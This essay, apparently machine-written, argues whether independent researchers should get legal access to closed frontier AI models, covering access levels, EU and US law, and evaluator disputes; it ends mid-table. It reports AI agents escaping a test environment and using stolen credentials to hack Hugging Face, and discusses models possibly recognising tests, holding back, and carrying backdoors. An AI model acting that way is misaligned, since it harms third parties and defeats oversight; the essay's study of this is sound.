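# Should independent safety researchers have a legal right of access to proprietary frontier AI models?

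## What a legal right of access would mean

A few companies own most of the strongest artificial intelligence models and run them on their own servers. Customers pay to send questions over the internet and get answers back. Outsiders cannot look inside a model, alter it or copy it unless the company agrees. Some safety researchers want the law to let independent people examine these models whether or not the owner consents. Proposals for such a right differ widely in what they would require of companies, and people often argue about one while picturing another.

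A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Two examples, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are *closed*, or proprietary. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a closed model as one that people reach only through an interface the developer controls, such as a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send it requests. Anyone may download, run and inspect an *open-weight* model. The report, which the London defence institute RUSI published with support from Google, also distinguishes the model from the system around it, including filters and other safeguards. A researcher who gets a refusal from a chat product may therefore have learned only about the filter.

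### Weights, and why a copy is worth stealing

A language model is a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called *weights*. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, has 671 billion of them. Training sets the weights by having the program predict the next piece of a text, measure its error, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this across a vast body of text.

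When someone puts a question to the trained model, the program splits the text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer combines what it receives with its own weights and passes on a new set of numbers, the *activations*. The last layer produces a score, or logit, $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

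$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model then draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Users see the drawn tokens, but the rest of this process normally stays on the developer's servers. Arguments about access are mostly about how much of it outsiders may see.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND describes the weights as encoding the core intelligence of an AI, and warns that an attacker who obtained them would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". A thief would avoid the developer's costs for data, computing power and staff, and could train away the model's refusals and use it without being logged. Resale is probably a weaker motive. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia lacks the hardware to undercut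 OpenAI's prices, except perhaps with a model that was both unreleased and unusually good value. Because a company can close an account at any moment but cannot recall a copy of the weights, many proposals for outside access stop short of handing them over.

### What each level of access allows

Researchers commonly distinguish black-box access (seeing only outputs), grey-box access (seeing or adjusting some internal parts) and white-box access (seeing everything inside). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) turns these into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, which also cover what the developer must disclose and how long the outsider has access. The levels are intended to specify what counts as the "appropriate" access that a European code of practice asks for.

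| Level | What the researcher can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts, read raw reasoning, try versions from different stages of training and a version without safety training, switch filters on and off | Standing instructions to the model, broad topics in the training data, safeguards in use | At least 20 working days |
| AL2, grey-box | All of AL1, plus fine-tune on their own data, change how the model picks tokens, read token probabilities and filter responses | All of AL1, plus tool and sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days |
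| AL3, white-box | All of AL2, plus read and change activations, read gradients, fine-tune towards their own objective, test filters directly | All of AL2, plus detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

Even AL1 gives researchers much more access than a paying customer gets. A researcher who can only send prompts learns how the model behaves on the questions they thought to ask. Charnock and colleagues note that sampling cannot efficiently cover all possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Current models also write working text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and reading it in raw form helps researchers tell a model that cannot do a task from one that is holding back.

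Researchers who can see token probabilities need far fewer samples. If a model gives a particular harmful one-token answer once in 10,000 tries, a researcher who can only sample needs about 10,000 attempts to expect to see it once, while one who can read the probabilities sees that token's probability of 0.0001 on the first attempt.

*Fine-tuning* means training a model further on one's own examples. It can remove the model's refusals, which gives a better idea of the most the model could do if misused. Some customers have had this access for years, but the developer can withdraw it at will. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will take no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027.

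With activations, a researcher can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's internal numbers, such as whether a reply is a lie. A researcher who is also allowed to change activations can alter one and see whether the answer changes. Gradients measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly, so they can guide a search for weaknesses that would otherwise rely on trial and error. Training records can help show what dangerous material the model has learned from. With a full copy of the weights, a researcher can do all the work on the model itself without asking anyone, even after the developer has retired the model.

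The terms are less settled than they appear in the table. AL3 does not require researchers to have a copy of the model, since the developer can serve activations and gradients from its own machines. But Hurel and colleagues define white-box access as full access to weights, architecture, training data and development documents. A statute that granted "white-box access" without defining it would not settle whether a university may take a copy of the model.

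The middle course, in which outsiders study a model through controlled means without holding a copy, is usually called *structured access*. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) proposed a "research API" based on minimal sufficient access, meaning only as much as the research requires. Their interviews and literature survey showed that the access researchers need varies greatly with what they study. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats the number of queries and the auditor's computing power as resources separate from the depth of access. If a law fixed only the depth, a developer could let researchers read a model's activations but limit them to a hundred queries.

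### Three legal instruments

A right can be a freedom to do something without punishment or a claim that obliges someone else to provide something. Governments also have powers of their own. People debating access to models conflate the three, though each places a quite different burden on a developer.

A *safe harbour* protects researchers from liability for research they can already do with an ordinary account. Developers' terms of service restrict some of this research. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) points to early uses of AI in job interviews and police interviews, which academics currently cannot test with some models, and proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws, and called on the US Congress to act.

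The safe harbour in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would protect researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions, provided they disclose flaws responsibly and do not take or misuse sensitive information. The protection against suspension goes further than the protection against lawsuits because it makes the company keep serving a customer it would rather lose, which is already a small duty to supply. This matters in practice because, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* observes, nobody can study these products without an account that the company can restrict. Still, neither protection would give researchers more access than other customers have.

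A *duty to supply* obliges the owner to hand over the model or open it for study. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) comes close to this. It proposes that policymakers create an "independently mediated" programme of structured access, in which someone other than the developer would presumably help decide who gets access. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a different version, in which researchers get a copy of a smaller relative of the closed model. This proposal depends on safety methods carrying over reliably from the small model to the large one, as the paper argues they do.

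The *power to inspect* belongs to the state. Officials, or auditors they appoint, examine the model, and outside researchers get only what the agency chooses to share. Governments can also request access without this power. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* describes a US order under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

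### An example: does the written reasoning match the computation?

A university team might want to test whether a released closed model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, matches its internal computation, a property researchers call *faithfulness*. People who monitor models read the chain of thought for signs of malicious intent or bad logic, and that check is much less useful if the model reached its answer some other way.

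In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this sort on two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They used three methods to check, at many points in the reasoning, whether the model had already settled on one of four multiple-choice answers. A second model read the text so far and judged whether it contained a final answer. The researchers also cut the reasoning off, made the model answer immediately, and measured the probability of each option. Finally, they trained probes to predict the eventual answer from the model's activations. If a probe can find the answer well before a reader of the text can, the model is writing out deliberation it no longer needs. This happened mostly on easy recall questions.

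Other designs depend even more on the model's internals. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares activations when the model answers directly with activations when it reasons first, to see whether both answers rely on the same internal representations. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks internal states across the layers and alongside the text. A team without access to internals can still plant a hint in the question and check whether the model admits to using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) surveys a body of such behavioural work and notes that none of it examines internal representations.

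To repeat Boppana and colleagues' test on a closed model, the university team needs raw reasoning that it can cut short (roughly AL1), token probabilities (AL2) and activations from every layer at every token (AL3). It does not need fine-tuning, the training data or a copy of the weights, because the developer could run the team's probes on its own servers. A rule that granted whole access levels would therefore give the team a good deal of access it does not need.

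Today the developer can refuse every item on the list, usually by not offering it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, and the service may refuse requests that try to elicit the reasoning in the reply. Anthropic says it does this to prevent misuse. OpenAI also shows only summaries. Both companies can return the full reasoning for use in later requests, but it is encrypted, so the team could not cut it off at a chosen sentence. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw text from the company's open-weight models, but OpenAI does not offer this for the models it hosts.

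Some proprietary models provide token probabilities and others don't. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an error message that they are unavailable for reasoning models, although posters mention exceptions. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, reports that two recent models no longer return them. As for activations, Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on any closed model.

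A safe harbour would protect the team while it planted hints and tried to elicit the model's reasoning, but it would not give the team access to the model's activations. A duty to supply could provide that access. Under a power to inspect, the team would have to persuade a public agency that the test was worth running.

### Who counts as an independent safety researcher

If a statute reserved access for "safety" research, somebody would have to decide which work qualified. That would be easy for a university team but harder for *Reasoning Theater*, because seven of its eight authors gave their affiliation as Goodfire AI, a company, and one as Harvard. The probes are also commercially useful because they can reduce the cost of generating text. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the model once a probe was confident, it generated up to 80% less text on the easier questions at similar accuracy.

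Independence is also hard to define. In the strict sense, an independent researcher takes no salary, fee or instructions from the developer. Hurel and colleagues require only that a *third-party evaluator* be an organisation distinct from the developer, so it can work by agreement with the company and sometimes for pay. Neither definition makes clear whether a researcher who accepts free computing credits counts as independent. Goyal and colleagues describe the choice as a spectrum, with a few embedded evaluators who see a lot at one end and a large body of more independent outsiders who see little at the other.

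Access can also serve different purposes. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes evaluators, who test a model's safety and security, from cybersecurity defenders, who want to use the model in their work. The forum post *Model access for third parties* similarly distinguishes using AI from studying it, and suggests that studying it calls for fine-tuning and access to internals.

These definitions matter more as access gets deeper. A safe harbour for prompting could cover almost anyone without much danger to the developer. A duty to supply activations on equally generous terms would let in rival companies and intelligence services. But letting the developer approve each applicant would restore the discretion that the duty was meant to remove. The idea of a *vetted researcher*, whom a public authority checks and approves, is a response to both problems. It moves the discretion to the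 authority, which then needs its own criteria.

### Why biotechnology is the comparison

Governments and research funders have tried all three instruments on privately owned *research tools* in biotechnology, the materials, methods and equipment that scientists need for other research, such as engineered mice or cell lines. Many countries' patent laws exempt some experiments from infringement. Patent offices require inventors to deposit certain living materials in collections that can supply samples to others, and the US National Institutes of Health has pressed the scientists it funds to share their tools. Regulators require data on genetically modified crops before allowing them on the market, and in the European Union they also require samples. Like model weights, mice and seeds can be reproduced once they leave the owner's hands, and a scientist with complete protection from lawsuits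 still needs someone to supply the first ones. The main difference is that a patent holder has to publish the invention, whereas AI developers protect their weights chiefly by keeping them secret.

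## Who can study closed frontier models today, and under what rules

At the end of 2026, outside researchers can study a closed frontier model if they buy an account, if the developer invites them, or if a government with its own access asks for their help. Most have only an account. European law now gives officials a way to obtain access, and the US government influences who receives new American models first, but neither gives independent researchers their own right of access.

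### Ordinary accounts and partner programmes

Anyone who accepts the terms of service can send prompts to a released model. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give approved researchers free credits, which lower the price of prompting a model but don't give deeper access to it.

Working with only the commercial product has costs beyond the missing internals and the filters in the way. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on requests may leave researchers with too few samples for a statistically significant result. This is a particular problem for rare failures. If a model fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives

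$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes 1,000 trials without a failure, researchers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. A model that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail about 3,000 times. Researchers with ordinary accounts can test a model only after its release, when any danger they find has already reached the public. Once a developer replaces a model, outside researchers cannot repeat earlier tests on the same version.

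Some developers also give selected organisations early access to their strongest models. Quartz (2026) describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a selective rollout of its Mythos model to cybersecurity partners, and OpenAI's Daybreak as a similar consortium. Anthropic had said it would extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). These partners get access mainly to protect software with the model's help. A safety researcher who wants to study Mythos itself has no one to appeal to if Anthropic refuses.

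### Invited evaluators

A few organisations get more than this because developers ask them to test models before release. They include the American nonprofit METR, the British government's AI Security Institute, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour among other things. Companies often commission such tests when no law requires them, and then cite the results as evidence that a model is safe to release.

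Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators typically had days rather than weeks to test a model. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues acknowledged that some recent evaluations had been longer and had included the model's chain of thought, but access still varied from one evaluation to the next.

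In one to three weeks, a team can run public benchmarks and standard attacks, which tend to expose only the obvious problems. It rarely has time to design new tests, repeat failed ones, or build the software (a *scaffold*) that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. A poor score may then mean only that the evaluators did not bring out everything the model can do. But developers have reasons to keep evaluations short. Their own staff must supervise the work, a longer evaluation can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators test a version the public never receives.

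Evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance was useful, but METR could not compare the two sets of results. Apollo raised a related difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in tests, which could mean that it was honest or that it recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports and transcripts would help evaluators distinguish between these explanations.

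RUSI expects that as models become more sophisticated, evaluators will need more access to help developers find weaknesses such as *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Each developer currently decides whether to provide that access. An evaluator can enforce a contract once a developer has agreed to it, but cannot require the developer to agree to one.

Some invitations now go beyond testing. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Within weeks, OpenAI was in an internal dispute over contact with METR.

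### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news spread that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The fullest account of both sides is an Associated Press story of October 9, carried by ABC News as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

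OpenAI said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the information was or who had received it.

The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers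 also warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors into the company.

OpenAI objects to how the researchers handled information, and Korbak reports hearing something similar from the company, so the two accounts overlap more than the headlines imply. The accounts differ on whether the contact was a normal part of the work, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) also suggests. The public evidence does not settle who is right, because that depends on internal policies and messages that outsiders have not seen.

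An invited evaluator relies heavily on the developer's employees who know which logs exist and which results look odd. The developer sets the rules on what those employees may share, investigates breaches and decides the penalty. Employees who are unsure what is allowed will probably say less, even if OpenAI was entirely justified in this case. A right of access could oblige a company to open a model to outside researchers, but employees who helped them would need separate protection.

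### What European law provides

The European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act or to investigate systemic risks (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The power took effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, and the office must consult the European AI Board before using it.

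Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office is meant to demand information from a provider under Article 91 before it turns to an evaluation. It can evaluate a model if the provider's answers are insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of experts issues a formal alert about systemic risk. A provider that refuses access faces fines.

Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The omission matters because the code alone reveals little about how a trained model will behave. The article's reference to other technical means is broad enough to cover weights, and MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that the Commission's draft procedural rules would explicitly let officials inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure as well as source code. The Commission has since adopted an implementing regulation,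 published on EUR-Lex, whose first recital repeats the Act's wording about APIs, technical means and source code.

The Commission decides when to evaluate a model and whom to appoint. The university team from the previous section, which wanted to compare a model's written reasoning with its activations, could not apply for access under Article 92. It would get access that way only if the Commission opened an evaluation, thought the test relevant to compliance or systemic risk, and appointed the team's members. The team could not compel the Commission to do any of this. The EU has given vetted researchers a claim to data held by large online platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent for models.

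The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses outside evaluators more directly. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. What counts as appropriate may follow best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, but the Code does not specify which kind of access corresponds to each. It is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

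Claude Sonnet 4 came out two months before the Code, but Sonnet 4.5 came out after it, and its evaluators still had only about a quarter of that time. An evaluator in that position can cite the Code when negotiating, but the Commission judges whether a signatory has kept its commitments. AEF-1, a separate standard for external evaluations, calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess the features under test, which is similarly open to dispute.

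### What the American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first and inspired the other two. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

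The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislating early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The law is therefore meant to produce evidence first. It relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims.

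California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, to disclose the extent to which those evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently satisfy the disclosure rule by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, so a researcher whom a developer has turned away cannot use SB 53 to gain access.

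The New York and Illinois laws share the same broad design. Duties to publish a safety framework or report an incident give researchers more to read, and a published framework lets them compare what a company promised with what its product does. These duties do not give researchers access to the model. An audit duty would bring in an outsider, but only for a defined task, and would not let any qualified researcher investigate their own question. Singer and colleagues support California's approach and still conclude that the state needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

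### Washington's role in releases

The federal government's involvement grew quickly in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for giving the government up to 30 days of early access to models, as described in the previous section. The framework would also let developers ask the government whether a model under development counted as a "covered frontier model" and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that would receive it next.

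The National Security Agency's director decides which models the order covers, using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities. Researchers appear in the framework's provisions only once, where agencies are to share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The trusted partners' job is instead to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A university safety group might qualify as a partner, but nothing in the order suggests that the role was intended for such groups.

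Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls that barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer's access to those models, as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access* (2026) reported. Researchers who depended on ordinary accounts lost access too, including those in the United States. The government lifted the controls on June 30 and Anthropic's Fable model returned, but Axios reported that Commerce kept the power to revoke access.

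OpenAI's next release followed a similar course without a formal order. On June 26 the company launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners. It said the government had requested the limited preview and that it had shared the list of participants with officials. The wider launch came after the administration approved it in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that the threat of export controls makes the framework voluntary in name only.

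In mid-July CNBC reported that a new programme, Gold Eagle, would go further and require Washington's approval for the partners in any new model launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as the government taking over a decision that companies had previously made. A White House official denied it, telling reporters that any engagement was voluntary and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

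The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group and a critic of the administration, but its case does not depend on anonymous sources. OpenAI itself said it limited the GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request. It is harder to know how free the company was to refuse. The order expressly bars using its framework as authority for mandatory licensing, but export controls rest on a different legal authority, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

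### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline and kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Staff went through the document with invited companies on August 4. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would get the details, which would be withheld from researchers, other companies and American allies. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, and on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it.

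Most of what the public knows about Trump's AI framework comes from unnamed people who attended briefings. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the government's review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final release, which reduces the risk that a model changes after it is tested.

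If those accounts are right, the government gets up to 30 days with a nearly finished model, several times as long as Apollo had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Independent researchers may not learn what the government finds. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, to pause public reports on its reviews while the administration implemented the order.

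Some of this should stay secret, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train to the test, and detailed results could help attackers. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that officials could keep the benchmarks classified and still publish a general threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. The same reasoning would apply to the criteria for trusted partners. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' concern that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. The more immediate problem for researchers is that they have no public procedure for asking to be a partner.

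A group that the government left off a partner list also could not sue under the order and would need to find some other law to rely on. The order's final section includes a clause, standard in executive orders, stating that it does not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that anyone can enforce against the government.

The June episode also raises a problem for any future right of access. If the EU gave European researchers a legal right to study American models, and Washington again barred foreigners from one of those models, its developer could face a European duty to provide access and an American order forbidding it. A right under US law would avoid that conflict, but Congress would have to decide whether it covered foreign researchers and whether it overrode export controls.

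### Bills before Congress

Several bills would replace parts of this arrangement with public rules. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, security testing and independent audits of frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees of serious incidents reported to it. The Center for American Progress cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at federal rules. It wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever a president restricts a model.

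Court review of that kind would do more for a company that the government had stopped from releasing a model than for a researcher whom the company had refused access. Of these proposals, the independent audits come closest to outside access, though how close depends on details such as who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether the auditor may publish the findings.

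## The case for a legal right of access

Under the American bills described above, companies would have to admit auditors, but a researcher whom a developer had turned away would still have no one to appeal to. A duty to supply would change that. The argument for one runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier models can seriously harm people who have no say in how developers build or test them.
2. The developer decides which tests outsiders may run on its models' internals, and has a large say in what they publish.
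3. Evaluators who work by permission can lose it.
4. Outsiders ask questions that a developer's own staff and chosen evaluators do not.
5. When a company puts others at serious risk, people it did not choose should be able to check how large the risk is.
6. So qualified researchers' access to these models should not depend on the developer's consent.

The first four premises are factual. The fifth is a principle, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

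The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the first premise, because OpenAI was running the test and another company suffered the attack. Goyal and colleagues mention a similar breach of Australian government websites. A developer that counts only its own losses will also test too little. Suppose an extra month of testing costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage points. If the accident would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion, the testing is worth $1 million to the developer and $21 million to society as a whole. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for some of the losses to others, but only those that victims can trace to the developer and that it can afford to compensate.

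The aftermath of the break-in is the best evidence for the second premise. Fortune (2026) argued that the public knew of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies involved disclosed them. That may be slightly too strong, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity and could have gone public itself. But according to Goyal and colleagues, California's SB 53 did not require a report, because it covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents". In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

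Companies have since promised evaluators more freedom. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. Even a company acting in good faith will sometimes cut too much, because readers can need information it considers a trade secret to judge the risk.

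The third premise has less direct evidence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report because he wants a job at the company and fears it will not invite him back. The comments on *Model access for third parties* contain a milder but real case. Someone asked whether METR could use Anthropic's Fable without the safeguards that block some AI research. One commenter thought METR might reasonably keep quiet about special access, since other groups would start pestering companies that grant it only out of goodwill. Another objected that safety groups were making the companies' arguments for them. A METR staff member wrote that METR was not very adversarial with developers day to day and did not ask for some things it could get. No developer in this exchange had punished an evaluator for a bad report, but people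 who depended on goodwill were already limiting their own requests.

On the fourth premise, Mozilla's 2024 report found that developers could favour research that matched their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testers for GPT-4 were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain, and later recruited more widely. Inflection, another developer, invited bioengineering specialists because it considered that field high-risk. These choices were defensible, but access for researchers with other concerns depended on the company coming to share them.

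### Who wants a statute, and who wants access by any route

Many people accept most of these premises without asking for a law. Mozilla's proposal for an independently mediated programme comes closest to a law. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes tools that let outsiders get answers about a model without seeing everything inside it, and argues that owners can therefore no longer treat secrecy as a conclusive reason to refuse scrutiny. It calls for policymakers to strengthen researchers' legal position, because owners in trials so far could reject any question. One of its examples is the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects and social media companies would have to give internal information to the approved projects.

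Others want the law to require audits. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, endorsed the bill that became Illinois's law, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026).

In September 2026 several heads of frontier companies called for *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to give these evaluators the same access as highly privileged staff, protection from retaliation, and funding that would continue even if their findings were unflattering. They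 also wanted companies to give independent researchers "additional, broader forms of access". The signatories hoped such conditions would be "standardized, codified, and enforced", which a statute could do, but they did not call for a right that researchers could enforce.

Supporters of a statute can use OpenAI's example to argue that one is needed even if companies are already opening up. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September. OpenAI may still expand the arrangement. If it does not, the evaluators can complain but cannot enforce the pledge in court.

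### Equal access for outsiders and insiders

*Model access for third parties*, the 2026 forum post, makes a different case for wide access, mainly concerned with AI as labour. It calls for "model access parity", meaning that safety researchers and others working outside a developer to make AI go well should have models as good as the developer's own employees have. As AI does more of the research, outsiders with an older model would fall behind however many people they hired. The post suggests that parity might be worth more than a tenfold increase in the staff of outside organisations.

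The argument depends on how quickly AI speeds up research. Let $U(t)$ be the factor by which the best model inside a company speeds up work at time $t$. If outsiders get each model after a delay $\delta$, insiders have an advantage of

$$\frac{U(t)}{U(t-\delta)}$$

If $U$ grows exponentially, this ratio is constant, so a three-month delay always leaves outsiders behind by the same factor. If $U$ grows faster than that, the same delay leaves them further behind over time. In figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress, insiders in June 2028 would write software 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and outsiders three months behind would write it about twice as fast. By February 2029 the speedups would be 84 times for insiders and 9 times for outsiders, and by May 2029 they would be 1,700 and 84. The insiders' advantage would grow from a factor of 1.4 to about 20 in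 under a year. The author expects these numbers to overstate the gap, since AI will help less with much of what outsiders do.

The post ranks five possible causes of a gap, from worst to least bad: a developer never releasing its best model, late release, safeguards that block legitimate work, high prices or usage limits, and a lack of fine-tuning. The author gave perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos's generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy, which has not happened. The author was also not very worried about safeguards, but one commenter replied that these had recently been a huge problem for their group's research. Access also varied, since OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for testing, while Apollo had no version of Fable without the strict filters on AI research.

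The parity argument supports a statute less directly than the numbered argument does. Its author does not propose a law, and allows that three to five organisations might capture most of the benefit, in which case a contract with each could be enough. Using a model for everyday work also requires a lot of computing power but not necessarily access to the model's internals, so a law written for parity could leave the university team without the activations it needs.

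### What the law could contain

The table outlines a statute based on the numbered argument. Most of the time limits are illustrative, but the minimum of 20 working days for testing matches the one in the European code of practice.

| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers at universities and other non-profit bodies in any country, with a question about serious risks to the public. They declare funding, shares, past work for developers and pending job offers. |
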